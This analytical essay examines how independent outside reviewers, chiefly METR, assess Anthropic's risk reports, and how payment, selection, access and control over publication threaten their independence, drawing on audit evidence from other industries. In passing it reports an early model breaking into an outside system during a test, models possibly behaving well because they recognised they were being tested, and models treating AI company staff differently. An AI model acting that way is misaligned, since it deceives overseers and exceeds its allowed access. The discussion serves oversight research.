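METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. The latest review of a sabotage risk report came out on 12 March 2026 and covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR has since reviewed chapters of Anthropic's broader risk reports instead.

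Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full text, including five passages it had removed from the public version. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR could therefore judge the full argument, which the public could not.

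METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. But it considered the reasoning weak in several places and thought some of the supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect bad behaviour if the model was capable of it. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

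How much a clean result should reassure a reviewer depends on the assessment's sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, and the model then passes an assessment. If the assessment would catch nine such models in ten, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If it would catch three in ten, the chance falls only to about 1.4%, even though the developer can report the same clean result in both cases.

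METR recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it hides misaligned reasoning. It also admitted that it agreed partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came from outside the report, and a reviewer working before the launch would not have had it.

Later evidence makes this reassurance less convincing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic missed the case in its first search for such incidents and found the relevant transcripts in August, while collecting material to share with METR. The incident does not refute METR's conclusion, because it involved an early version that lacked the usual cyber safeguards and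 had been told it was in a simulation. But when METR wrote in March that no major incident had followed the release, a break-in by an earlier version had already gone unnoticed for weeks. The discovery also shows that preparing for an outside review can turn up evidence before the reviewer reads anything.

Anthropic revised its report after METR's review but did not change the release. It gave METR the revised report on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match. METR still recommended that readers use its review of the original version, from 11 February. The model was already on the market by then, so the review could not have influenced the decision to launch it.

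### Later reviews, and a sharper disagreement

METR (2026) published a more critical review in May. It examined the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff who used the model. METR thought the answers were weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it could do all of the work.

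METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had accumulated since the release. METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

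This result is awkward for anyone who wants reviewers to judge a release before it happens. A reviewer who had to decide in February, based on that report, might have objected to a model that METR later considered low-risk on this count. The objection would have been reasonable because the report's argument was poor, and Anthropic could perhaps have answered it with better evidence. Here too, the company was expected to revise its text. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

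In October METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the outcome by saying that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

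In the much deeper November review, METR used a private version of the August report and extensive internal data to assess how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The report sets a warning threshold for this risk, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI began to accelerate the work. Anthropic said it had not reached that point, but admitted it was less confident than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

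This disagreement could have practical consequences, because a warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high. The public has little way to tell who is right. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which would be a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

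METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another competent reviewer might have read the same files and reached the opposite conclusion about the threshold. Deeper access therefore gave the reviewer more knowledge, but it also made the review harder for the public to check.

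### Limits of time and method

So far, outside reviewers have usually had to choose between assessing a model early and assessing it thoroughly. METR finished its assessment of Mythos 5.1 before the release, but with little access. Its November assessment drew on far more evidence, but appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered.

Permanent access could ease this, because a reviewer who already knows the company does not have to start again with each model. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The METR arrangement is too new to show whether METR can reach a thorough conclusion before a launch.

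More time would not solve every problem. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result shows only the minimum it can do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. To reach that view, it had to supplement its tests with the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said that setting a limit by testing alone would require it to build more hard tasks, and developers may release another model while it does so.

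Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that differences in method make results hard to compare. Few people are qualified to conduct these audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since it cannot check work that none of its members understands.

The quantity of material is another obstacle. After discovering the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. No human team could read that much, so an outsider repeating the search would also have to rely on AI, and would need to know how often it misses such incidents.

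Models may also behave differently depending on who is using them. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to give AI company employees more cautious answers. A developer's own staff might therefore see somewhat better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do this, which makes the problem harder to detect.

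Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced, because a sample of past conversations does not help reviewers anticipate problems that have yet to occur. Records of real use show more natural behavior than tests do, but before the first release there may be few of them, and they come from a smaller and less varied group of users than the model will eventually have.

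### The security cost of wider access

Many of these limits would shrink if reviewers could see more, but each additional person or computer with access gives a thief another way in. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluations:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities elsewhere
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
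- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It matches these risks against six types of access, from querying a model to seeing its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. The purpose is to let developers and reviewers discuss the danger of a particular kind of access instead of arguing about openness in general. A reviewer who wants to test safeguards may need only to query the model, and a developer should not refuse that request on the grounds that someone could steal the weights.

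Hurel and colleagues write that developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information to do their work well. They recommend, among other measures, giving each person only the access a task requires and ending it when the task is done. These limits reduce the damage a stolen password can do. They also constrain the review, because a reviewer who finds something unexpected may need files outside the original task and more days than the agreement allows.

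## How does a reviewer come to depend on the developer it reviews?

A reviewer that cannot work without the developer's models, files and staff has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A reviewer can also become dependent because the developer pays it, chooses it or decides whether it may publish. Individual reviewers may own shares in the developer, have friends there or hope to work there one day.

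### Money, selection, access and publication

Many of the organisations that assess AI models are small, which leaves them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the US energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen stood to lose those fees as well as its audit fee, and by their account it ignored signs of fraud.

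Accenture is in a somewhat similar position. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may want a good relationship with a leading developer even if the evaluations bring in little.

A developer that pays its reviewer often selects it too. Several proposals would have the state license private reviewers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers against goals that the state sets. Under most of these proposals the developer would choose and pay its own IVO, which is the main complaint in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A developer can also select a reviewer it doesn't pay. If it picks people whose published views it already likes, they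 can work honestly and still reach the conclusion it expected.

Even a reviewer with its own funding and mandate needs the developer's agreement to examine a model before launch, unless it has a legal right to access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Outsiders can test the public version later, but by then the developer has decided to release it.

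The fourth tie is that a reviewer may need the developer's permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A reader who finds only favourable reviews of a model therefore cannot tell whether unfavourable ones went unpublished.

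Reviewers may also have personal ties to a developer, which are harder to see in a contract. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the people qualified to assess models come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares in a former employer for some time. Others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that professional rules would generally find a conflict of interest if an accountant had lived with or dated the people they audit, and that METR might have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it.

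### When honesty pays

A simple model shows how strong these ties have to be before they threaten a review. Suppose a reviewer has found that a model is unsafe and must decide whether to report this or approve the model anyway. Let

- V be the value to the reviewer of future work from the developer
- d be the fall in the chance of getting that work after an adverse report
- q be the chance that someone catches a false approval
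- L be the reviewer's loss if that happens

An adverse report costs the reviewer dV in expected future work. A false approval costs it qL in expected losses. Honesty therefore pays when

qL ≥ dV

If future work is worth $5 million and an adverse report cuts the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, then d is 0.4 and a false approval gains the reviewer an expected $2 million. If outsiders catch only 5% of false approvals, a reviewer who is caught must lose $40 million to offset that gain. If they catch half, $4 million is enough. One way to raise q, the share they catch, is a back-check, in which a second reviewer independently inspects a sample of cases to test whether the first one told the truth.

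Small reviewers may not have enough to lose. One worth $10 million cannot lose $40 million, so with the same temptation it has a financial reason to be honest only if q is at least 20%. In reviews of AI models, q is probably low because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for months, and when harm does come, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the reviewer hid the danger or missed it.

If someone other than the developer assigns the reviewer, d falls to zero. The reviewer then loses no future work by giving an adverse report, so honesty is in its interest however small q is. This holds only if the developer has no influence over the next assignment. If the developer can veto candidates or complain about them, d rises again.

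The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and the law, which would lead many reviewers to report a danger even at a loss to themselves. It also applies only when the reviewer knows that the AI model is unsafe, so it does not cover honest mistakes. V need not be money, since a non-profit that takes no fees may value the prospect of further access more than a contract.

### Reviewer shopping

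Even if every reviewer is honest, a developer that can choose among them has an advantage. Suppose a model is unsafe and each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that all three reject it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. A developer that can publish any one approval therefore has a 48.8% chance of getting one, more than twice its chance with a single reviewer.

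The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, that the developer can try all three and keep rejections secret, and that one approval satisfies the public. Reviewers who use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance. If the three always agreed, the chance would stay at 20% and the developer would gain nothing by shopping around. Adding reviewers raises the chance. AI Frontiers describes a Connecticut pilot under which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. With five reviewers and the same assumptions, the chance would be 67%, though the pilot's rules may not allow a developer to try them all.

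A duty to publish every review would help a great deal, because in nearly four-fifths of the cases where the developer obtained an approval from one of the three reviewers, readers would also see two rejections. But a developer could still read past reviews and approach the most lenient reviewer first. A publication rule would not reveal this, because there would be no rejection to publish. Strict reviewers would also lose business over time or become less strict.

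### What each safeguard changes

Most proposals for keeping reviewers independent combine several safeguards, because each one deals with only some of the ties.

| Safeguard | What it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the reviewer | Selection, and the hope of being chosen again | Control over access and publication; personal ties |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Direct payment | Selection, if developers still choose; control over access |
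| Limit on the share of income from one client | Reliance on one developer's fees | Selection by each client |
| Ban on shares in the developer | Personal profit from a launch | Fees; hope of a later job |
| Rotation after a fixed term | Long relationships; the value of renewal | The first selection; hope of a later job |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | Hope of a quick move; loyalty to a recent employer | Fees; friendships |
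| Disclosure | None of the ties directly | All of them, but in public view |
| Right to publish | Control over publication | Selection; control over access |

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would pay into a common fund, for example 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money, but an independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would switch to reviewing another company after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

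Paying reviewers from a shared fund would remove the direct payment, but the fund would still depend on developers as a group. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked an assessment could stop paying. With five equal contributors, the fund would lose a fifth of its income from developers, which is a much weaker threat than one company's power to end a contract with its only reviewer. The formula for contributions would also need care, because a levy that counted only equipment a developer buys for itself would miss its spending on cloud services and leases. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested assigning pollution auditors and paying them centrally, together with back-checks.

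Limiting the share of a reviewer's income that comes from one client keeps V small relative to everything else the reviewer could lose. Suppose an exposed false approval would cost a reviewer all its future work from every client. If one developer supplies all of that work and d is 0.4, honesty is in the reviewer's financial interest only if the chance of exposure is at least 40%. That minimum falls to 6% if the developer supplies 15% of the work, and to 4% if it supplies 10%. Under British rules for financial auditors, a firm generally may not audit a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10% of the firm's fee income, or an unlisted one that supplies more than 15%.

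A reviewer funded entirely by fees would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit on income from any one client, and there are fewer than ten frontier developers. It would have to earn money elsewhere, perhaps by reviewing smaller companies or by consulting. If it consulted for the developers it reviewed, it would have the same conflict of interest as Arthur Andersen, which consulted for Enron while auditing it. The limit therefore has to count all income from a client, not just review fees.

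A ban on owning shares would prevent a conflict of interest that assignment and pooled funding cannot. An evaluator who used to work for a developer might still own $2 million of its shares. If an adverse report lowered the share price by 5%, the evaluator would lose $100,000, whoever assigned and paid for the review. But a strict ban would exclude many former employees until they could sell their shares, and they are some of the people who best understand how a developer works. A reviewing organisation could instead keep former employees who hold shares off reviews of that developer.

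Rotation works by reducing V as the end of the term approaches, since a reviewer that has to leave anyway has no renewal to protect. But each change of reviewer loses knowledge, because the new one has to learn how the company works. With releases only months apart, a new reviewer might still be learning at the next launch.

Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. They also say others should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain from a larger market for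 audits, although the independence rules would also restrict them.

Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, but it changes the least in the model. If a reviewer discloses that a developer pays it, chose it and can end its access, its V and d stay the same. Disclosure may raise q a little, because readers who know of a conflict will probably check the work more closely. METR was open about its social ties, and Gyges drew on that for a criticism, but the ties remain.

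AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to certification by IVOs. An insurer that judged an AI model too leniently would have to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital. Its L is therefore large, and it can't avoid it by saying its mistake was honest. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but leniency would be expensive for the insurer that offered it. The approach works less well for the worst accidents, because an insurer has nothing more to lose once the damage exceeds its capital.

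### Reviewers that live on donations

METR avoids the most obvious tie to developers. It is funded by donations, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which removes one way that gains from a developer's rising share price could fund its reviewer. METR says its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its assessments of companies, to disclose those that remain.

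METR does accept access and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November and used the tokens mostly for data analysis. METR has enough money that it depends much less on free tokens than on access. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews there, which required Anthropic's consent however much donors gave. Donors may also give partly because METR sees things that other outsiders do not, so losing access could eventually cost it money as well.

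A reviewer funded by donations can come to depend on its donors. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists every gift of $70,000 or more in *Funders*, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a list lets readers see how much an organisation relies on one source and check whether that source has an interest in AI companies. A donor with no such interest has no commercial reason to want a model approved, though its views about AI may influence which reviewers it supports.

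Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has at the company. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke this authority, but the claim that METR is not independent enough is harder to reconcile with METR's record. Five months after METR's critical review of May 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much deeper access, and in November METR publicly disagreed with the company again.

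So d seems to have been small for criticism of that kind in this relationship. But METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat METR if METR reported that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to release, which is when independence would matter most.

### Anthropic's terms and the control over publication

In its October 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A week later, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The terms give reasons to doubt that it would, though they are better than what outside reviewers had before.

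Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture fits poorly with Anthropic's own definition. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. These investments are not fees, and Accenture's gives it something to protect. But if Accenture's future profit from working for Anthropic were $100 million, the temptation at d = 0.4 would be $40 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, honesty would be in Accenture's financial interest only if it stood to lose at least $800 million from being exposed. Unlike a small non-profit, a large consultancy could lose that much.

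Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly, as Stanciuc reported, and that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It also said that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. So for now the developer and its evaluator have to negotiate funding, access and reporting themselves, and the developer has the stronger position.

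METR receives no fee, but it depends on Anthropic for the means to do its work. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Using company equipment helps prevent leaks, but it also means Anthropic could end the review by disabling a few accounts. Anthropic is discussing a similar role with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

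The hardest bargaining has been over publication. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take their secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

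Two of the measures under discussion would prevent leaks but make evaluators somewhat less independent. Company employees might watch the evaluators at work, which would also show the company what the evaluators were looking for and could discourage staff from speaking freely to them. Evaluators working inside one developer might also be barred from working inside others at the same time. A large evaluator could still send separate teams to different developers if this rule applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator could work inside only one developer at a time and would depend on it far more, which is what a limit on income from one client is meant to prevent.

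Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. This improves on the terms of METR's October review of the misalignment chapter, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether. But Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The November assessment was heavily redacted under these terms, but METR was able to publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

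A developer has nothing to redact when a reviewer works only from published documents. But almost everything a reviewer learns through an employee's access is non-public, so better access gives the developer control over more of the evidence. The secrets a company most wants to keep can also be the facts that matter for judging risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Redaction also lowers q, because another expert who cannot see the evidence will struggle to show that a reviewer drew the wrong conclusion from it.

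OpenAI's arrangements suggest that a developer can also cut back the access it has promised before it signs a contract. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, among them METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that the assessors were well chosen but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the September 2026 accord, a voluntary agreement signed at the White House in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

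In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on reviewers' private judgement at all. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk, and that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to trust opaque judgements. An auditor of company accounts can keep the files confidential because other accountants know what the auditor should have done with them, but nobody has comparable rules for judging whether an AI model might resist human control. The case for redaction is that some evidence could help rivals or malicious actors, and that a developer that had to publish everything might let reviewers see less.

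Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public would get a summary or redacted version of the report, while the full text would go to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. A regulator with the full text could check whether the public version was fair and whether the redactions protected real secrets. The board could check this too, but its members would share the developer's interest in the result.

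## Do rules against conflicts of interest work?

Nobody has yet run a controlled test of conflict-of-interest rules on reviewers of AI models. The best evidence comes from other fields in which a company needs an outsider's approval. The strongest study is a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, because the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then had independent engineers measure the pollution again.

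### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this market produced little reliable information. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

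Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Each audit team needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could withdraw it for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. People now propose similar licensing and rotation rules for AI reviewers. Gujarat's rules did not make the reports reliable. They may have helped somewhat, but nobody has compared Gujarat with a similar state that lacked them.

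Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant.
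- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system. These plants' auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 93% of plants as within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Auditors tended to report a figure just below the limit, so that the plant looked compliant but not suspiciously clean.

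The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the reform, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, though. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings at plants under the reform fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

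Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

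The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them severely.

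### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show the effect of each part of the reform, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not test the parts separately and still get meaningful results. In the honesty condition, assignment and central payment lowered d and back-checks raised q, but nobody knows whether either change would have been enough alone.

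When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing is consistent with the pay having an effect, but the researchers did not randomise this part, so something else might have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that back-checks mattered by themselves. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant in the old system reported more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

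Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, a plant can pick a lenient one. Back-checks alone have the same weakness, because plants would still hire auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. And if nobody checks the work, auditors can keep a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and report what they reported before.

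The Gujarat experiment is therefore not evidence that pooled payment alone would work for AI reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund for AI assessments is closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested, because it would choose the assessors as well as pay them.

The experiment also lasted only two years. In a longer one, the engineers who did the back-checks might have started to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market of this kind. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, based on what they call strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

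### Changing only the payer

Bond ratings offer evidence on the effect of who pays, separate from other conflicts of interest. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

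Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy cannot easily explain the rise, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

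The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If it had become more optimistic about all companies, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

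This is good evidence that payment influences judgement, but it comes from one agency's switch half a century ago. The comparison also shows that S&P's ratings rose but not whether they became less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends payment by issuers. It concluded that this gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government-sponsored ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, which they could have done while rating all of them too generously. A release decision depends more on the level of danger than on the ranking, since a reviewer could rank five AI models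 correctly by risk and still approve two that should have failed.

Other payers can distort ratings too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so those investors benefit when a high-yield bond gets a generous rating. Companies that use AI could have a similar interest. If the law allowed them to use only certified models, and they paid the certifier, the certifier would have a reason to pass the models they wanted.

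A reviewer may also have a conflict of interest through its owners. Between 2001 and 2010, two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. A rule that only bans an AI reviewer from owning shares in a developer would miss this kind of conflict. The rule would also have to cover investors who own large stakes in both.

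### Competition for customers who want to pass

New York State's system for testing car emissions resembles most proposals for independent verification organisations. Drivers choose among licensed private garages, and the state sets the fee, so garages cannot compete on price. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

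*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with more and fewer competitors nearby, controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one more car passed for every hundred that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor probably had about three times this effect.

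Garages that are close together might differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that only competition for customers would explain. Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours at facilities that test only their own fleets, such as a city's police cars, and so do not need to attract customers. Competition clearly raised pass rates for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had nearly no effect for newer cars. New facilities, which still had to find customers, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Competition did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around.

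These patterns make leniency the most plausible explanation, but Bennett and colleagues caution that the results do not definitively prove cause and effect, because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random.

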